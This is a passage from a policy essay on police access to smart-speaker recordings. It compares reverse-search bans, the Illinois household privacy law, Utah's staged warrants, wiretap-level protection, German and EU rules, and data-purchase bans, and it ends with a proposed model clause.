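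Not scanning audio also has unequal effects. Police solve fewer crimes in Black neighbourhoods and never learn of many crimes there. In Washington, D.C., residents reported only 12% of the gunfire that ShotSpotter sensors detected, according to a study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac. Some of those detections may have been mistakes, but the gap is large. Supporters of scanning can fairly argue that poor communities suffer from too little protection as well as too much policing.

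Scanning smart speakers would be an odd way to correct this. It would reach only people who own a speaker and whose recordings are still stored. Under current default settings, it would find far more audio from Amazon's customers than from Apple's or Google's. Two neighbours could commit the same offence and face different risks of being caught because they bought different speakers. Experienced criminals would also soon learn which settings to change.

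### Guests, leaks and longer storage

A scan would include the voices of many people who never accepted any company's terms. A visitor who avoids smart speakers at home has no practical way to stay out of a friend's recordings. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who helped transcribe them. It judged that 153 of them came from false activations, including bedroom conversations and business calls.

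*Glass Half Empty*, Bambauer's 2016 science-fiction essay, suggests one reply. It describes a device called the Ruby that records everything its owner does, and argues for stronger rights to collect information and weaker rights to spread it. Under that approach, a guest would have little ground to object to being recorded but more ground to object if somebody shared the recording. This makes sense for a wearer who wants a record of an assault. It is less reassuring for a guest whose words go to the police, since the guest would want to prevent that kind of sharing.

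Recordings can also reach strangers by mistake. In 2018 an Amazon customer in Germany asked for his data and received about 1,700 recordings of somebody else. The magazine *c't* identified the other man from what he had said, including names and requests for local weather, so removing names from an account would not have protected him. Amazon blamed human error and called the mistake an isolated case.

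Such a leak can happen at a company that never helps the police, but scanning could add to the risk. If the company stored labels such as "possible domestic violence" with the clips, a thief could go straight to the most damaging recordings instead of searching through millions of routine requests. If police came to rely on scans, they would also have a reason to oppose early deletion, and a household whose recordings are now deleted after three months might have several years of them on a server.

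## Choosing rules that restrict access

Courts may take years to decide how the Fourth Amendment applies to home recordings. Until then, legislators and companies largely control how far police can go. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress could add protections or leave the matter to judges. On the day of the *Chatrie* ruling, which concerned location data, EPIC (2026) called for legislation.

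The main options affect the three forms of search very differently:

| Rule | Single-account demand | Stored-audio scan | Live-listening order | Main cost to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reverse searches | Allowed | Forbidden, if the ban covers audio | Largely unaffected | Cases with a good clue but no suspect |
| Warrant rule for household devices | Needs a warrant | Needs a warrant, which a judge might grant | Unaffected in Illinois | Small, since companies already insist on warrants |
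| Permission with conditions | Unaffected | Allowed in stages | Unaffected | Delay, and no scans for minor crimes |
| Wiretap-level protection | Allowed for listed crimes if other methods fail | Practically impossible | Already applies | Slower murder investigations |
| Ban on buying data | Police cannot buy the recordings | Police cannot buy an archive to scan | Unaffected | Cheap leads |
| Local processing and short retention | Little for the company to hand over | Little for the company to scan | Still possible if the company controls the software | Lost evidence, including evidence of innocence |

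### New York's proposed ban

The New York State Assembly's *Reverse Location and Reverse Keyword Search Prohibition Act* (2025) would bar state courts from ordering either kind of search. State and local agencies could not buy the results, ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, or get another government to run the search. Defendants could have evidence from these searches excluded, along with anything it led to, even if police would have found it anyway. People whose records police obtained illegally could sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

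These penalties are severe, but the bill might not cover a search for a scream. It defines a keyword search by what people "electronically searched for". Asking Alexa how to get blood out of a carpet arguably fits that definition, but a recorded scream does not. The location rule covers orders about devices in an area "as measured" by satellite positioning, phone masts, Wi-Fi or similar methods. The gunshot warrant for Mill Street would select speakers by the address on the account, so a court might decide that this rule doesn't cover it either. A legislature that wants to ban stored-audio scans should explicitly mention recordings and transcripts.

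A ban also blocks the most narrowly targeted searches. The bill would have stopped the search for the Denver address in *Seymour*, and it has no exception for emergencies. If a kidnapper boasted of asking Alexa an unusual question, New York police might be unable to ask Amazon who did so, even if a child's life were at stake. The FBI could still ask, because a state cannot bar federal agents from seeking a federal warrant.

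The proposal has been in committee since 7 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the proposal in 2027 if it doesn't pass by then.

Ohm's proposal, published in Lawfare, is a softer, nationwide ban. It would add section 2703A to the Stored Communications Act, forbidding reverse searches except the kinds Congress lists, starting with geofence warrants under strict conditions. Police could not scan stored audio until Congress voted to allow it. That is a sensible default for a new technique, since police ran thousands of geofence searches before the Supreme Court considered one.

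### The Illinois household law, clause by clause

Illinois has a law specifically for devices in the home, the *Protecting Household Privacy Act*, in force since January 2022. It bars state and local police from obtaining "household electronic data", or directing anyone else to acquire it, unless an exception applies. It does not bind federal agents.

The Act's definitions are narrower than its title suggests. It covers devices intended mainly for household use but excludes phones, tablets and computers, so it protects a question to Siri through a HomePod but not the same question through an iPhone. It probably does not cover wearable recorders. Protected data means any information or input "provided by a person" to the device. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, points out that the definition does not depend on whether the person provided the data knowingly, so it should cover recordings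 from false activations. It is less clear whether the definition covers the sound of a gunshot, which may not count as "provided by a person."

The first exception is for an ordinary search warrant, which police can seek for any crime. The Act does not require the warrant to name a household, so it does not settle the dispute about reverse warrants.

Illinois police may also act without a warrant to answer an emergency call about the device's user, or to prevent death or serious injury in a kidnapping, abduction or hostage-taking. In the second case, the recordings must be the only data that could prevent the harm, and there must be no time to get a warrant. Federal law is much looser and lets a company disclose recordings if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Illinois police must also ask a judge within 72 hours to approve what they did, and if the judge refuses, courts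 cannot admit the recordings.

The last exception applies when the device's owner or anyone in possession of it consents. An officer who has seized the speaker cannot give that consent, but a violent husband who owns it can consent to the release of his wife's conversations.

The *Protecting Household Privacy Act* requires Illinois police to destroy recordings they obtain within 60 days if they file no charges. The Illinois General Assembly's 2021 bill had proposed 30 days. A supervisor can keep particular recordings that are relevant to an ongoing investigation, an exception that covers most unsolved murders. The deadline also does not apply once police file charges, so if a search of 94 speakers led to one arrest, the Act would not make police delete the other households' recordings.

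Police may share recordings only for limited purposes, such as a criminal case, and a company may not hand over more than police requested. Courts presume that illegally obtained recordings are inadmissible, but prosecutors can overcome this presumption by showing that the officer reasonably believed an exception applied. The Act creates no new right to sue. Other laws still govern live interception, and grand juries can still subpoena whatever they could before the Act.

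The Act does not require police to notify the household or publish how often they use these powers, and no reported court decision appears to have applied it. It probably changes little in practice, because Amazon, Apple and Google already demand a warrant for recordings. Its main value is that companies could not drop that policy for Illinois police, and small companies without one would have to follow the same rule.

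### Utah's staged warrants

Utah permits reverse searches but makes police return to a judge as the search becomes more intrusive. Its rules have covered location data since 2023, and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Investigation Amendments* (2025) extended them to keyword searches from 7 May 2025.

Under the Utah Code's *Access to Reverse-Location and Reverse-Keyword Information*, police first need a warrant to get results without names. If they want more data about some of the devices, they need another warrant specifying those devices. To learn who owns a device, they must show probable cause to believe that it "was used or otherwise implicated in a crime". In *Chatrie*, police took similar steps without going back to a magistrate.

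The application must also open with a printed warning that the search may cover people who had nothing to do with the crime. This warning seems an easy and useful way to stop a busy judge from mistaking a reverse warrant for an ordinary one.

Other conditions are weaker. Police can use a geofence for any felony and for some misdemeanours, including the illegal taking of protected wildlife. The list of crimes that allow keyword searches is shorter and is mostly violent and other serious felonies. Police must provide a map for a geofence warrant, but the law does not limit how large an area or how many hours the warrant can cover.

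Police do not have to destroy unrelated data until prosecutors decline the case or the courts finally dispose of it, which could take years. Until then, they may not use location data from the search in any other investigation. With audio, the other matches are worth keeping for a while because the defence may want to show that the detector also flagged slammed doors. A court could hold these matches under seal so that detectives cannot browse them.

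Utah requires notice to the owners police identify, normally within 90 days, though a judge can delay it. Under this rule, the 16 people in *Chatrie* whose movements police saw but whose names they never learned would not have been notified. A company already knows who its customers are, so it could notify them without revealing their names to the police.

Like the New York bill, Utah's keyword rules cover people who "electronically searched", so they would not apply to a scan for screams. Their staged structure would still suit audio well if the legislature extended the definitions. Investigators would have to file several applications where one might have been enough, but that is a modest burden in a murder case.

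### Treating stored audio like a wiretap

Police need a wiretap order to bug a kitchen, but only an ordinary warrant to collect a recording that Amazon made there the day before. The family may lose as much privacy either way. Congress could therefore require police to show the same grounds for collecting any stored audio recorded inside a home as they must show for a wiretap.

That would effectively prohibit broad scans, since police could not connect each household to the crime or the suspect. It would also make some reasonable demands for a single account's data harder. In the Swansea case, Daniel White had already confessed by phone before detectives examined the Alexa recordings. A judge applying a strict necessity rule might have ruled the recordings unnecessary, although they gave the court a much clearer timeline.

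The Wiretap Act's list of crimes also includes mail fraud, so a legislature that wants to reserve home audio for the most serious cases should write a shorter list. Even a demanding standard works only if judges apply it, and American judges have historically refused very few wiretap applications. This may be because prosecutors prepare the applications carefully or because judges rarely hear arguments against them.

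### Private life in German and European law

German law sets a limit on surveillance that applies however serious the crime. In 1998 Germany amended its constitution to let police bug suspects' homes, normally with the approval of three judges. In March 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment, with two judges dissenting, but struck down much of the legislation implementing it.

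The court held that human dignity protects a core of private life, which includes intimate conversations at home with a spouse or close friend. If police hear such a conversation, they must stop listening, delete any recording and make no use of it. The state may not weigh this protection against the need to solve a murder. Talk about crimes that someone has committed is outside the core, even when it takes place in an intimate setting.

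The rule can prevent prosecutors from using important evidence. In 2005 Germany's highest criminal court excluded a secret recording of a murder suspect talking to himself in a hospital room. His words seemed incriminating, but the judges held that thinking aloud when alone belonged to the protected core.

In 2004 the court also said that police might have to avoid purely automatic recording, so that somebody could interrupt it when a conversation became intimate. This is a problem for an audio scan, because the software would have to process a conversation to find out whether it was intimate. In 2018 the same court went further, holding in a case about licence-plate readers that an automated check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system compares, even if there is no match and the system deletes the data at once. Under Kerr's filter-setting test, those drivers would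 not have been searched.

In June 2019, the interior ministers of Germany's states prepared to discuss police access to data from voice assistants, televisions and other connected devices. Germany's data-protection commissioner and opposition parties objected. Officials replied that they wanted to examine stored data with a judge's approval and had no plans to listen in on people. Their answer left a gap much like the American one, because German prosecutors can obtain stored data under ordinary seizure rules, which are less strict than the rules for bugging a home.

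A broad scan would be difficult to defend under European Union law. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice said that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The e-evidence regulation, which took effect in August 2026, lets a judge in one member state order a provider in another to produce stored content. The crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must normally specify the user or account, so the procedure is of little use in a search for unknown people.

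The EU's AI Act also regulates software that identifies people from recorded voices or faces. Police may not use this software in an untargeted way with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. A search for a kidnapper's voice among 10 million accounts has such a link, so that rule alone might not prevent it.

### Stopping police from buying recordings

A warrant rule is much less effective if police can buy the same data. In April 2026, a senator told colleagues that the FBI's director had recently confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data (Congressional Record, 2026).

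The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. It passed the House in 2024 but failed in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB-667/ SB-679*. It is now part of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which would also renew Section 702 for four years with new limits. The Senate referred that bill to the Judiciary Committee in March 2026. A House bill with a similar ban has also been in committee since March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026).

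Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their prospects afterwards depend partly on whether Congress renews Section 702 first, because supporters of the purchase ban will lose bargaining power if it does. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some members want to renew the programme in the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal before then, because he expects the new Congress to insist on "a very different 702". Democratic supporters of the programme have not said whether they would use the defence bill to renew it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden, who introduced the Senate bill, opposes a renewal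 without major reforms and says he has never felt so close to achieving them.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025) forbids state and local agencies to buy the contents of electronic communications, precise location data and several other kinds of personal information unless they have a warrant or a court-issued investigative subpoena. Courts may not admit evidence that police bought illegally, and police may not cite it to obtain a warrant. Without the second rule, an agency could buy a recording illegally and then use what it learned to get a warrant for the same recording.

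EFF calls Montana the first state to close the data-broker loophole, but notes that police there can still get the information in other ways, such as with a warrant. A purchase ban therefore does little to restrict a scan that a judge has approved. Investigators lose some cheap leads under a ban, mostly from location data, since there is no known market in voice-assistant recordings.

### Remedies, counts and audits

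The Stored Communications Act does not exclude evidence that police obtain by violating it. If police got an Alexa activity log without the court order that the Act requires, a judge could exclude the log only if they had also violated the Constitution or another law. The customer could sue for damages, but anyone who relied in good faith on a warrant or court order has a complete defence.

The Senate's surveillance bill would fix some other weaknesses. It would require a warrant for all stored content, including older messages that the Act now lets police obtain with a subpoena. In June, Rep. Warren Davidson's office (2026) announced a separate Email Privacy Act with the same aim, and that bill is still pending. The Senate bill would also extend the warrant rule to nearly any online service, which would largely end the argument over whether the Act covers a request to Alexa. However, a later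 section of the bill limits the changes to federal agencies.

If a detective hears a recording of an innocent family's argument, the family needs to know about the search and be able to sue. The *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a warrant for any search that significantly affects someone's privacy and let people sue over Fourth Amendment violations. The bill has been with the House Judiciary Committee since April.

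Public counts would help the public judge how the power is used. Under the Senate bill, judges would report each January on every application for stored data, including the type of records, the suspected crime, the company and the agency. The courts would publish the totals in June. But judges would not have to report how many accounts each search covered.

Agencies may also ignore reporting rules. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 57* (2023) requires a state commission to publish data on reverse-location warrants and bars agencies that do not report from receiving the commission's grants. That penalty may well be necessary. KSL's *Majority of Utah law enforcement agencies still not following sexual assault data* reports that, for the second year running, more than half of the state's law enforcement agencies missed the deadline for sending figures on sexual assault cases to the same commission.

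An independent audit can check things that a count cannot. An auditor could add test clips of gunshots and slammed doors to the archive and see which ones the detector flagged. The auditor could also compare the company's search log with the warrants courts issued. Someone would have to pay for the audit, but that would be far better than discovering after several wrongful arrests that the detector did not work.

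### Keeping recordings off company servers

A company cannot scan recordings it does not have. Google's handling of location records is the best example of what a technical change can achieve. In 2023 Google announced it would move Location History to users' own devices, encrypt any backups and normally delete new users' records after three months. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that the change, made in July 2025, "apparently insulates" these records from geofence warrants.

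No legislature had required the change, which protected people in every state at once. But it also had drawbacks for customers. They could no longer view their history in a web browser, and in March 2025 a technical fault erased some people's records. Those without an encrypted backup could not recover them.

After Google's change, police could still ask phone companies for tower dumps, as investigators did in Mississippi, or buy location data from a broker. It is unclear how many cases police solved by other means and how many went unsolved because of the change.

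A voice assistant that processed requests on the device and kept no copy elsewhere would end stored-audio scans, and police would have to seize the speaker itself. But many requests still need a more powerful computer than a speaker contains. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which does not store personal data, is a compromise. End-to-end encryption could similarly protect a saved history if only the customer had the key.

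Short retention is easier to achieve. A speaker that makes six recordings a day will produce nearly 11,000 in five years. If the company deletes each one after 30 days, a scan will find at most 180 from that speaker. Police who act quickly can have the company preserve recordings, but under current law only for up to 180 days. In the New Hampshire murder case, the order for the Echo recordings came almost two years after the killings. With 30-day deletion, police would have had to obtain them much sooner, and so would a suspect who hoped they would prove his innocence.

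Companies can reverse these choices, as Amazon did when it withdrew its local-processing option in 2025. A government may also press a company to weaken its security. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers in February 2025, after the UK government reportedly ordered it to provide access. A Lawfare article on *Chatrie* argues that leaving businesses to regulate government access to private information seems untenable. Legislators could require companies to delete recordings after a short time unless the customer chooses to keep them longer.

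Local processing also does not prevent live listening. If a company can update a speaker's software remotely, a court might order the company to make the speaker send audio to the police. Only a physical microphone switch that software cannot override would reliably prevent this, and people would have to remember to use it.

### A model clause

None of these rules is enough by itself. A law for home recordings could combine the strongest parts of them:

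> 1. No government agency may obtain, buy or search audio or transcripts from a voice assistant or home recording device, or ask anyone else to search them, except as this section allows.
> 2. An adult whose voice is in a recording may agree to its release.
> 3. A judge may issue a warrant for the recordings of a named person or household, limited to stated dates and a stated crime. If a life is in danger, police may act first but must apply for a warrant within 48 hours.
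> 4. A judge may order a search across households only for a killing, kidnapping, rape or shooting, and only if:
>    (a) other reasonable methods have failed or would take too long;
>    (b) the search covers at most 30 minutes and only homes within 300 metres of a stated place;
>    (c) independent tests on household audio have measured how often the detector is wrong; and
>    (d) the recordings are more likely than not to contain evidence of the crime.
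> 5. The company shall send matches to the judge without names. The judge may release only the parts that contain evidence of the crime, and may disclose a name only on probable cause to believe that it will help solve the crime.
> 6. The court shall seal the other matches for the defence and destroy them when the case ends. Within 90 days, the company shall notify every household whose recordings anyone heard, unless a judge allows a delay.
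> 7. Courts shall exclude evidence that an agency obtained in breach of this section, even if it acted in good faith. They shall publish how many households each search covered and how many recordings people heard.
> 8. A device may be made to record only under a wiretap order for a named place.

The Mill Street gunshot warrant easily meets several of these conditions. It concerns a shooting, covers ten minutes and stays within 300 metres. But police would still have to provide test results for the detector and explain why they could not ask the neighbours for their recordings under paragraph 2. The suburb has about 94 of the company's speakers, so officers could probably knock on every door.

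The hardest condition to meet is paragraph 4(d), which deliberately requires more than probable cause because almost every household is innocent. In the suburb, the chance that a speaker was recording was about 8% during a single shot and 24% during a 20-second burst, so a judge would have to refuse both requests. In the dense city, the chances were 54% and 94%. If only half of the city's speakers were close enough to pick up the sound, the chances would fall to about 32% and 75%, and only the search for the burst could go ahead.

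Suppose the judge allows it and one clip contains the shots and a shouted name. The judge could release those few seconds and withhold a couple's conversation from earlier in the clip. The judge could also disclose the account holder's name if police needed to ask what else that person had heard. Utah's test would probably prevent this, because a witness's smart speaker was not "used or otherwise implicated" in the shooting.

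The clause would not make the search lawful everywhere. A federal judge in Texas would still have to consider *Smith*, since no statute can authorise what the Constitution forbids. The clause would also rule out a nationwide search for an odd phrase that a kidnapper admitted saying to Alexa. A legislature could add an exception for such cases, but the exception should require proof that the offender said the phrase to the device. Otherwise, police could use it to search for a victim's name.

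The limit on distance also has an unwelcome effect. A legislator who wanted to protect more households might reduce it to 100 metres. That would cut the number of speakers by almost nine-tenths, but in the city it would also lower the chance that at least one of them recorded the burst from 94% to about 26%, so the judge would have to refuse the search.
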